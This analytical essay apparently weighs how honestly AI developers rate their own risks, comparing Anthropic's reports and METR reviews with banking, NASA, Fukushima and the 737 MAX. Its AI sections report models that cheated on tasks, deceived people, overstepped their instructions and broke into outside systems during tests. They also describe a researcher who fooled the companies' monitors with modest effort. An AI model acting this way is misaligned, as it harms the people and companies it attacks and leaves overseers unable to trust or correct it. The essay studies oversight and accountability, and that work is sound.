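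Requiring proof of safety has a problem too, because nobody can prove that anything is perfectly safe. Critics of the collider safety arguments were told that their standards would forbid dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. A regulator could avoid both extremes by scaling the burden of proof to the harm, so that a company would need much stronger evidence to dismiss a threat to millions of people than a threat to a few.

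As with testing, a lack of alarming reports from monitoring is reassuring only to the extent that the company would receive such reports if something were wrong. Part of Anthropic's August argument, as thezvi paraphrases it, is that the company would notice if its models were behaving very badly. He replies that Anthropic failed to notice the misconfigured cybersecurity tests that came to light in July, in which its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times.

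In August, though, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" because it had become less certain, even though its argument still supported "very low", thezvi explains. He would have done the same even if he had accepted all the company's claims. If one step on Anthropic's scale were a factor of ten, the increase would be nearly as large as the one from the median to the mean in the earlier example. Since the scale has no numbers, outsiders can't tell whether one step was enough.

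## Developers' reports of 2025 and 2026 against outside reviews and later events

If developers understate their risks, outside reviewers should find mistakes that mostly make the systems look safer than they are, and companies should later have to raise the ratings they gave those same systems. If developers report accurately and the danger is growing, ratings should rise from one generation of models to the next, but the ratings of older models should not need revision. If developers exaggerate, reviewers should find less danger than the companies claimed.

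Upward revisions and critical reviews are weaker evidence of understatement than they seem, though. Anthropic's ratings started at "very low", so nearly any revision would be upward, even if its errors were random. Reviewers who check an argument that a model is safe also tend to look for flaws in it, and rarely for reasons to worry less. Factual mistakes that were later corrected and new information about a system that a company had already rated are better evidence.

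### Anthropic's ratings and METR's verdicts

Anthropic published five assessments between October 2025 and August 2026. Three of them dealt only with sabotage or misalignment.

| Date | Document | Misalignment or sabotage | Automated research | Known chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | Not rated | Not rated |
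| February 2026 | Report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Not rated | Not rated |
| February 2026 | First company-wide Risk Report | Very low but not negligible | Very low | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Update on Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Not rated | Not rated |
| August 2026 | Second Risk Report | Low | Low | Higher than in February, but not above low |

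The pilot report went through several drafts before Bowman and colleagues published it, and METR saw an unredacted version. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't pushed the model to make its chain of thought look innocent. (The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions.) Anthropic replied that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The mistake mattered because such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning.

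METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. By a rough count, nine of those 12 weaken one of Anthropic's reassuring claims and three are requests for a clearer explanation. METR did not suggest in any of them that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its chain of thought, though METR considered this unlikely.

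In February 2026 Anthropic gave a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, almost the same rating in its *Sabotage Risk Report*. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with the rating but was much more critical of the reasoning. METR thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of Anthropic's tests as artificial, so good behaviour in them was weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It also thought Anthropic had provided very little evidence of the limits of what the model could do on its own.

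METR's own tests gave it some reason to worry. While measuring the models' abilities, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in 5, although it had used different equipment and checks for each. It concluded that Anthropic's tests might have missed other misbehaviour, some of it more severe. It was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from those tests.

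METR said it would have been less confident in its overall agreement if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

METR's May review covered the automated research section of Anthropic's first company-wide report. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on that evidence. Months of public use without worrying reports helped persuade METR.

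When Anthropic gave the rating in February, the model had been public for a few weeks at most, so much of the evidence that persuaded METR didn't exist yet. Anthropic's rating was probably right, but the company was more confident than its published evidence justified. Anthropic also sent METR some material privately, including examples of the model's mistakes, which lowered METR's estimate of the risk. Since Anthropic had left this favourable evidence out of what it published, it wasn't simply choosing whatever made it look good.

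In each review, METR picked out the main claims in Anthropic's argument and judged them one by one.

| METR's review | Claims judged | Fully agreed | Mostly agreed | Uncertain | Claims with a significant flaw in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot report | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 report | 15 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| May 2026, automated research section | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

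METR chose the claims itself and chose different ones each time, so small differences mean nothing. The increase from 3 flawed claims out of 16 to 8 out of 15 is large, but it doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic became less honest. It is easy to argue that a weak model is harmless by showing that it fails at difficult tasks. Anthropic was losing that argument as its models improved, so it became harder to justify the rating, which stayed the same.

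METR's agreement with Anthropic's "very low" rating is also less precise than it sounds. In its review of the pilot report, METR described the risk as both "low" and "very low". In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" in its summary table, then wrote underneath that the risks were "low" for each of its priority threats. If the two organisations use the words this loosely, METR might have agreed with "very low" while thinking the risk was ten times higher than Anthropic did.

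### April and August

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, covered Claude Mythos Preview, which was much more capable than Opus 4.6. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but said it was riskier than earlier models because it was better at getting around restrictions and people used it with less supervision.

Anthropic also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think they were dangerous at this level of capability, but said they showed "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". Three days later it corrected the document, which had suggested that Anthropic had tested its whole system for monitoring training by attacking it. Anthropic had attacked only one key component.

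As part of its case for Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that it would have seen warning signs if an earlier model had been consistently pursuing dangerous goals, and that it had seen none. It gave this argument less weight than before because the gap between the earlier model and Mythos Preview was unusually large. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a post questioning the related claim that Anthropic's assessment would probably have detected such goals in Mythos Preview itself.

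In August Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The company also had a more capable model to assess. The unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, thezvi reports. One would expect an honest company to raise its rating if its models were becoming more dangerous.

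Whether the automated research rating went up depends on which part of the February report one compares it with. A news story on Webull reported that Anthropic now rated this risk "low" and was less confident than before, because its best tests no longer detected improvements in the models. February's table said "very low", which suggests an increase, but the sentence under the table supports rud.is's statement that the rating "stays at" low.

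The rating for known weapons is the clearest case of an earlier rating that was too low. When Anthropic rated the risk in February, it didn't know that its filters were off for contractors, and it later raised the rating. The models hadn't changed, so growing capabilities can't explain the increase.

### What METR could publish

METR depends on the companies it reviews to give it access to their models. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and free tokens to use their models.

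Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's March and May reviews but didn't use it. METR rephrased one minor point in March to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6, and Anthropic redacted nothing in May. The veto still matters because a reviewer who knows the company can block a review may soften it without being asked.

However, METR was free to say publicly, while the work was going on, that it was reviewing the reports. If Anthropic had blocked a review, people would have noticed that it never appeared. They wouldn't have learned what METR had found, but the embarrassment would have made a veto unattractive.

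METR published two versions of each of these reviews, one assessing the report as METR first received it and one accounting for Anthropic's corrections. Having both helps in measuring bias, because a final report revised after months of outside criticism is weak evidence of how the company behaves when nobody is checking. In March, Anthropic's revisions removed two significant issues and six minor ones.

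Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't done so when thezvi wrote about it. The report included an official review by Claude, and one of the concerns in it matched one of thezvi's. But Claude is Anthropic's own product, so this doesn't count as an outside review.

### The other developers

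OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish test results for individual models and safety frameworks that set out capability thresholds. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes assessments of a single model at its release as the current standard. These assessments mostly address whether the model has reached a threshold and don't produce a series of overall risk ratings like Anthropic's, so there is much less to compare with later events.

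METR's pilot study of rogue deployments comes closest to a common assessment. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI.

METR found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. They were worse at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

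It also found that the companies' monitors had caught plenty of real misbehaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read the reasoning of a model that has to write it down. This is reassuring for today's models, but only while they can't plan without writing.

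These findings apply to the industry and reveal little about individual companies, because METR avoided inviting comparisons between them. The companies couldn't block the report, which was an improvement on the earlier reviews. But any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also omitted some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor central to its assessment.

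OpenAI has given GPT-6 Astra the most alarming rating of any current model. In August it slowed the model's release because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities. On 1 September it classed Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Two days later it began giving selected customers access, but kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Reuters later reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. That model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

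OpenAI's "Critical" rating and its decision to shelve a finished model count against the idea that developers always rate their models as safe enough to sell. The rating probably did little commercial harm, since OpenAI could restrict the dangerous capabilities and release the rest, and a company can advertise such a rating as proof that its model is powerful. Shelving a finished model, however, gives up revenue. But OpenAI made both decisions after its agents had attacked another company, when it was under a lot of public pressure to look careful, so they may not show how it behaves under less scrutiny.

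### Would the companies have noticed?

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, happened in July during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic then searched its own records and found the break-ins described earlier, which its models had carried out.

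Anthropic (2026) has since described four such incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic reported three on 30 July, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR. The fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

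Anthropic did not notice this incident for about seven months. In that time it twice rated the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low", and METR agreed partly because weeks had passed without major incidents. METR's statement was accurate, because it referred to public use and the incident happened in a private test of an unfinished version. But METR might well have been less confident if it had known about the incident.

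The incidents don't directly disprove Anthropic's claim that it would notice a model consistently pursuing dangerous goals of its own. In these cases, each model was trying to complete the exercise it had been given. Anthropic found no coordination between models and no attempt to conceal evidence.

The lack of concealment still weakens the argument. If nobody noticed models that weren't hiding anything, the fact that nobody had noticed a model hiding something is weaker evidence that no model was. Anthropic can fairly reply that it monitors ordinary internal work more closely than it monitored these tests, and that the models ran without the safeguards that protect its public products. Its claim about warning signs might therefore hold for ordinary use but not for tests. However, Anthropic had presented the absence of warning signs in earlier models as general evidence about the results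 of its development process.

The incidents can't be used to estimate how often Anthropic notices misbehaviour, because the list includes only cases that staff failed to notice promptly. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. That is fairly strong evidence that such break-ins were rare, but weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour, because the search looked for signs of internet access.

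Anthropic also changed its explanation. On 30 July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that the systems they were attacking were simulated. After a longer investigation it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic had not foreseen misbehaviour this severe from its tests before release.

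Newer monitors might do better. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch this behaviour. Another new set, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because that reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. In a simulated recreation of the incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world.

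### Which way the mistakes went

The reviews and later disclosures contain at least seven factual mistakes by Anthropic that someone corrected.

| What Anthropic first said or assumed | Correction | The mistake made the risk look |
|---|---|---|
| Training put negligible pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought | The pressure may not have been negligible | Lower |
| Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious tasks unnoticed | It probably scored lower than reported, because the experiments had methodological problems | Higher |
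| No employee surveyed thought Opus 4.6 met the research threshold | One never directly answered | Lower |
| It had tested the whole monitoring system for training by attacking it | It had attacked one key component | Lower |
| Its biological weapons filters were on | They were off for contractors | Lower |
| The July incidents were closer to operational failures | The models' misalignment also played a part | Lower |
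| There were three incidents | There were at least four | Lower |

If mistakes were equally likely to make the risk look higher or lower, at least six out of seven would make it look lower about 6% of the time. That is suggestive, but the evidence is weaker than the calculation implies. The last two mistakes come from the same hurried announcement, so they aren't independent. Reviewers also examine reassuring claims more closely than alarming ones, so they are more likely to find mistakes in the reassuring ones.

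The company's own checking could produce the same pattern without dishonesty, because staff who check alarming results more often than reassuring ones would think they were being thorough. This is the self-deception described at the start. Suppose mistakes in both directions are equally common and each check catches half of them. If staff check alarming results twice and reassuring results once, a quarter of the mistakes that exaggerate the risk will survive, compared with half of those that understate it. Two thirds of the surviving mistakes would then make the risk look lower.

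Anthropic corrected several of these mistakes itself, some of them, as far as we know, without outside prompting. thezvi, who is often critical of the company, thought the August report revealed a lot of alarming information that Anthropic hadn't been obliged to disclose. A company intent on misleading people would have kept quiet about some of it. But his favourable opinion was conditional on Anthropic not having left out the worst.

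Counting mistakes also penalises openness. If Anthropic had published nothing, this table would be empty. The emptier records of Google, Meta and xAI don't show that those companies estimate their risks more accurately, and nobody outside can tell whether their estimates are better or worse. The table covers only one company over ten months, and that company probably isn't typical, because a firm that volunteers to have its reports reviewed may be more careful than the others, or more worried.

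Anthropic's mistakes seem to lean towards making its models look safer. However, METR never concluded in its reviews from October to May that an overall rating was wrong, and only the known-weapons rating clearly turned out to have been too low for the models it covered. It is impossible to say how large the understatement was, because Anthropic rated the risk in words rather than numbers before and after.

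Anthropic has also signed an agreement, initially for eight weeks, for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who will be allowed to share confidential information. METR will judge nearly the same evidence that Anthropic used for its own account, so any difference between the two accounts will measure bias better than the earlier reviews could.

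## Industries where firms calculated their own risk: banks, spaceflight, nuclear power and aircraft

Anthropic has published overall risk ratings for only about a year, and no catastrophe has tested them. Large banks have reported their own risk estimates to regulators since the 1990s, and they lose money often enough for economists to check those estimates against actual losses.

A bank funds its loans and investments partly with borrowed money and partly with its shareholders' money, or *capital*. Losses come out of capital first, so a bank with very little of it can fail after a bad month. The international Basel standards therefore require banks to hold more capital against riskier holdings. Some banks may use their own models to calculate this risk, once a regulator has approved the models. Reporting a lower risk usually benefits these banks immediately, because they can then hold less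 capital and lend more or pay more to shareholders.

### Bad days on the trading desk

For the shares, bonds and currencies that it trades, a bank reports its *value at risk*, which is the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. If V is the bank's recent average figure, scaled up to cover ten days, the bank must hold roughly

k × V

in capital, where k is normally 3. A day on which the bank loses more than its reported figure counts as an *exception*. Five exceptions in a year bring extra scrutiny and a higher k, which reaches its maximum of 4 at ten exceptions.

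The increase in k is a weak deterrent. A bank whose honest V is $100 million has to hold $300 million. If it reports $80 million instead, it holds $240 million. At the maximum penalty it would hold $320 million, only $20 million more than if it had been honest. Regulators can also stop it from using its own model, which is a more serious threat. But the bank holds less capital immediately, and any penalty comes months later, when it may be easier to raise money.

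*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks take advantage of this. It used 497 bank-quarters of data from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. A bank with an accurate model should have about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, however much risk it takes, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher figure.

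The researchers compared each bank with itself at other times and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. They estimate that such a bank underreported its risk by about 20%. This estimate is plausible, because underreporting by 20% would produce about 1.35 extra exceptions a quarter if daily gains and losses follow a bell curve.

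The effect was more than twice as large at banks with big trading businesses, and it was stronger after a bank's share price had fallen. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same drop in capital was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. Banks with less capital also reported figures that followed recent market swings less closely. This suggests that they chose convenient assumptions about how much prices would move, though the statistical evidence for this pattern is weaker.

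An innocent explanation is that a bank with a bad model could lose money in a crisis, which would reduce its capital, and then have more exceptions because the model was still bad. To test this, Begley and colleagues looked at banks close to the limit of five exceptions a year. A bank with three exceptions in the past nine months can expect to stay under the limit if it is careful. A bank with four will probably exceed it anyway, so it has less to lose by reporting a low figure. The quality of a bank's model shouldn't change sharply between three exceptions and four, but the banks just above the line had about five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as those just below.

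This test is clever, but it relies on only 24 bank-quarters above the line, and a bank with more past exceptions may simply have a worse model. The main result also comes mostly from the financial crisis. Without the period from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the link between capital and exceptions is not distinguishable from zero once the researchers compare each bank with itself over time and with other banks in the same quarter.

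### Two estimates for one borrower

For loans, the most important estimate is the probability that the borrower will default within a year. In 2007, Germany began letting banks use their own estimates to set the capital they held against their loans. Regulators approved the banks' models one portfolio at a time, which took years, so in the meantime a bank's estimates determined its capital for some loans but not others.

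*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used this delay to run a test close to the one suggested earlier for AI companies, asking the same question when something depends on the answer and when nothing does. It studied 45 German banks from 2008 to 2012. The main comparison covered firms with loans from at least two of these banks, where the risk estimate affected the capital one bank had to hold but not the capital another had to hold. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. Raising a typical estimate by that much would have increased the capital the bank needed for the loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

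The researchers also compared the estimates with actual defaults. Where the estimates had no effect on capital, they roughly matched the number of defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high in later years. Where they did affect capital, they were too low in all five years. The banks charged more interest on these loans, an average of 8.8% compared with 7.9%, so they probably knew that the loans were riskier than they had reported. But the researchers could work out interest rates for only a small part of the sample.

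Banks don't seem to have lowered their old estimates, since the estimate for an existing loan didn't change significantly when the loan moved to the new system. The gap grew with new lending. By 2009 banks had underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks became less likely to record bad news that calls for judgment, such as doubts about a firm's managers. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, and they say their paper isn't about fraud.

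The loans that the banks rated safest had the largest errors:

| Default probability the bank reported | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital needed per €100 of unsecured lending, using the bank's estimate | Using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as many | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
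| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital, an increase of about 76%.

Some of this pattern would appear even if the banks had no motive to understate risk. If their errors were random, the loans with the lowest estimates would include many that they had underestimated by accident, just as the most confident of five AI companies is likely to be too confident. Behn and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing estimates for the same firm. The understatement was still larger for safer firms, but only by about 7% between the safest and riskiest quarters.

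American banks often share large loans, so several of them estimate the default probability of the same borrower. *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the estimates that 15 banks gave regulators for 14,870 shared loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the banks sharing each loan, and another's were 69% above it.

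Banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates, by about 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point by which their main capital ratio was lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the difference between weakly and strongly capitalised banks reached about one percentage point, which is large compared with the median estimate of 0.7%. Plosser and Santos calculate that this could change the risk rating of a typical loan, and so the capital it requires, by about a third.

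Comparing banks' estimates with each other, and not with actual defaults, couldn't show which banks were right or whether every bank sharing a loan had been too optimistic.

### What the weakest banks had in common

All three studies found more understatement at banks with less capital, which gain most from a low risk estimate. For the quarter of German loans that came from the best-capitalised banks, the estimates were if anything too high. This fits the earlier example of a developer facing a 1% limit, where the companies that the rule would actually stop had the strongest motive to understate their risk.

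Optimistic management could explain both low risk estimates and low capital. Plosser and Santos therefore compared each bank with itself over time, and the link between the two remained. They also found that the default probabilities reported by weaker banks explained the interest those banks charged less well. An optimistic bank should use its optimistic estimates to set interest rates, so this suggests that the weaker banks left information out of their reported estimates that they used when setting rates. This part of the study covered only eight banks.

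The theory that banks understate risk to save capital is sometimes too flexible. Behn and colleagues found the largest proportional understatement on loans to safe firms, and attributed this to capital rules under which a small reduction in a low estimate saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos found the largest absolute gap on loans to risky firms, and attributed this to the same rules, under which a bank must reduce a high estimate by more to save the same amount. The two findings can both be true, because a quarter off a 4% estimate is one percentage point, while a quarter off a 0.4% estimate is a tenth of a point. But if the theory fits either result, neither is strong evidence for it.

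The evidence is better on the general question of whether banks understate their risk. In *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), the published version of their study, Plosser and Santos again found that banks with less capital report lower risk estimates, and that the effect is greater for large, risky and opaque loans. Three teams using different data and methods found that banks understated risk where they stood to gain from it. The understatement was typically 20% to 30% in the two studies that measured it for comparable banks or loans.

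### JPMorgan changes its model

These averages can hide much larger changes at a single bank. In early 2012 a London unit of JPMorgan Chase held a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The unit was over its value-at-risk limit until the end of January, when the bank switched it to a new model that cut its reported value-at-risk by about half. The position eventually lost $6.2 billion.

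According to the Los Angeles Times (2013), Senate investigators concluded that JPMorgan Chase had ignored numerous warning signs and tried to hide the losses from regulators and the public. Their report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013), treats the change of model as one of the ways the bank got around its own limits. Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* adds that approval for the changes went up to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and that an official from the bank's regulator agreed that the new measurements should have been a warning sign.

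JPMorgan's own task force blamed a series of operational errors in the new model, as GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reported. In one, a spreadsheet divided the change in a price by the sum of the old and new prices instead of their average. If a price rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet calculated 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. The error made the market look half as volatile as it was.

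That was probably an honest mistake, but motive may still have played a part, because staff who needed a lower figure had little reason to look for an error that produced one. If the mistake had doubled the figure, the unit would have been even further over its limit, and someone would almost certainly have checked the spreadsheet.

In May the bank went back to the old model, which raised the unit's reported average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. Outsiders could see how much the change of model had mattered because both figures covered the same position over the same period. No AI company has yet published such a comparison after rewriting a threshold. JPMorgan kept changing models after that. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* counted at least four models for the same position since January 2012.

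### The Space Shuttle

When the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, a presidential commission investigated. One member, the physicist Richard Feynman, asked people at NASA to estimate the chance that a flight would end in the loss of the Shuttle and its crew. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. He wrote in his appendix to the commission's report that the higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

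He found a similar spread for the main engines. NASA's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that built the engines, at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000. Rocketdyne had a product to defend, and its engineers' estimate was about 33 times lower than that of NASA's engineers but ten times higher than that of NASA's managers.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure but didn't say which was right. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep its funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean that they hardly communicated with their own engineers.

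Near the end of the programme, NASA's safety analysts recalculated the risk of past flights using what they had learned since. They put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights, including Challenger's, and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. If the recalculation is right, the managers' estimate was about 10,000 times too low for the early flights, and the engineers' was about ten times too low.

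The engineers weren't disinterested, but they are the closest available comparison because they had the same evidence as the managers and less at stake. Compared with the engineers' estimate, the managers understated the risk about a thousandfold. Both groups also fell short of the later recalculation by a further factor of ten, which looks like honest error about a new machine. The recalculation may itself be slightly too high, since at a risk of 1 in 10 per flight there was only an 8% chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster safely.

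### TEPCO's two tsunamis

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant, which stood 10 metres above sea level, and three reactors melted down. Using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, TEPCO had officially estimated that the highest tsunami the plant could face was about 6 metres.

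TEPCO also had a higher figure. A government panel had said that a very large earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's east coast, and in 2008 TEPCO's analysts calculated that such an earthquake could cause a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. Managers considered the scenario too hypothetical to act on, and asked the civil engineers' society to study the question further. TEPCO told its regulator about the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

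The Japanese parliament's independent commission concluded in July 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made. That October, a reform task force inside TEPCO admitted that the company could have taken better precautions. It said TEPCO had feared that new safety measures would alarm local people, encourage lawsuits and the anti-nuclear movement, and perhaps force it to shut down its reactors until the work was finished.

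Companies rarely admit in writing, as TEPCO did, that they avoided safety measures because of what people would conclude from them. TEPCO's admission resembles Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic, except that it came after the accident. By then TEPCO was under new management and wanted permission to restart other reactors, so it had something to gain from blaming its old culture.

TEPCO could choose which calculation to treat as official, so it didn't need to falsify anything. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence, partly because it doubted that the evidence for the higher tsunami estimate was reliable enough to have required them to shut down the plant. Some seismologists had also doubted that evidence. As with the biological risks that Anthropic could neither confirm nor dismiss, the result depended on whether the company had to prove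 the plant was safe or someone else had to prove it wasn't.

### Four seconds on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilots, using data from a single sensor at a time. Boeing assumed, as federal guidance allowed, that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds.

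Because of this assumption, Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, not a "catastrophic" one. American rules allow a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one up to about once in a billion, so the assumption made the permitted failure rate 10,000 times higher.

Faulty sensor data triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing hadn't tested how pilots would cope with the many simultaneous alarms that such a failure would cause. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing hadn't told its regulator,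 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about the result.

The House committee also documented that Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and that it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the regulator required that training. A more serious hazard rating would have drawn attention to the software and made the training harder to avoid.

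After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after that analysis. So even a high estimate from an agency with no commercial stake may not change a decision quickly.

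### Estimates that were right or too high

Official inquiries follow accidents, and accidents are more likely where people have underestimated the risk. Suppose many firms estimate their risks without bias, but their estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The firms that have accidents will typically have underestimated their risk by a factor of about 3.3. If the typical error is a factor of ten, they will have underestimated it by a factor of about 200. An investigator who studied only accidents would wrongly conclude that the whole industry was hiding its risks.

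This effect could explain part of what happened at Fukushima. It doesn't explain why NASA's managers and engineers gave different estimates of the same risk, or why Boeing kept silent about its test pilot.

The bank studies avoid the problem because they include banks that had no trouble, and they contain a lot of overstatement:

| Period | Exceptions per bank per quarter | Expected from an accurate model |
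|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 | 0.63 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Whole period | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The banks in Begley and colleagues' sample overstated their risk in calm years, when they had far fewer bad days than they had predicted. In the crisis they had more than twice as many as predicted. Over the whole period, their estimates appear accurate because these errors offset each other. An earlier study that Begley and colleagues cite found that six large American banks also overstated their risk between 1998 and 2000.

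Incentives may explain the overstatement too. Begley and colleagues suggest that a bank with few exceptions reports cautiously to avoid the extra scrutiny that a fifth exception brings. A bank with plenty of capital can afford to do this, so the same rules probably pushed estimates up at well-capitalized banks and down at banks short of capital. Only three of the 15 banks in Plosser and Santos's study gave default estimates significantly below the median for the loans they shared, and most were above it.

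One estimate of risk in spaceflight was much too high. In 1989 Trudy Bell and Karl Esch reported in IEEE Spectrum that General Electric had done a calculation for NASA in the 1960s that put the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and returning them safely below 5%. NASA then made seven attempts to land and succeeded in six, and all 21 astronauts came home. If the chance had been 5% each time, the probability of a record that good would have been about one in ten million. The engineers did improve the spacecraft after the calculation, so the estimate may have been less wrong about the early designs.

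According to Bell and Esch, NASA's leaders thought that publishing such a number could do irreparable harm, and the agency avoided numerical risk estimates for years. Its managers therefore had little practice with them when Feynman asked for theirs. An estimate that was too high had discouraged NASA from making better ones, and the same could happen to AI companies if their first published numbers prove embarrassing.

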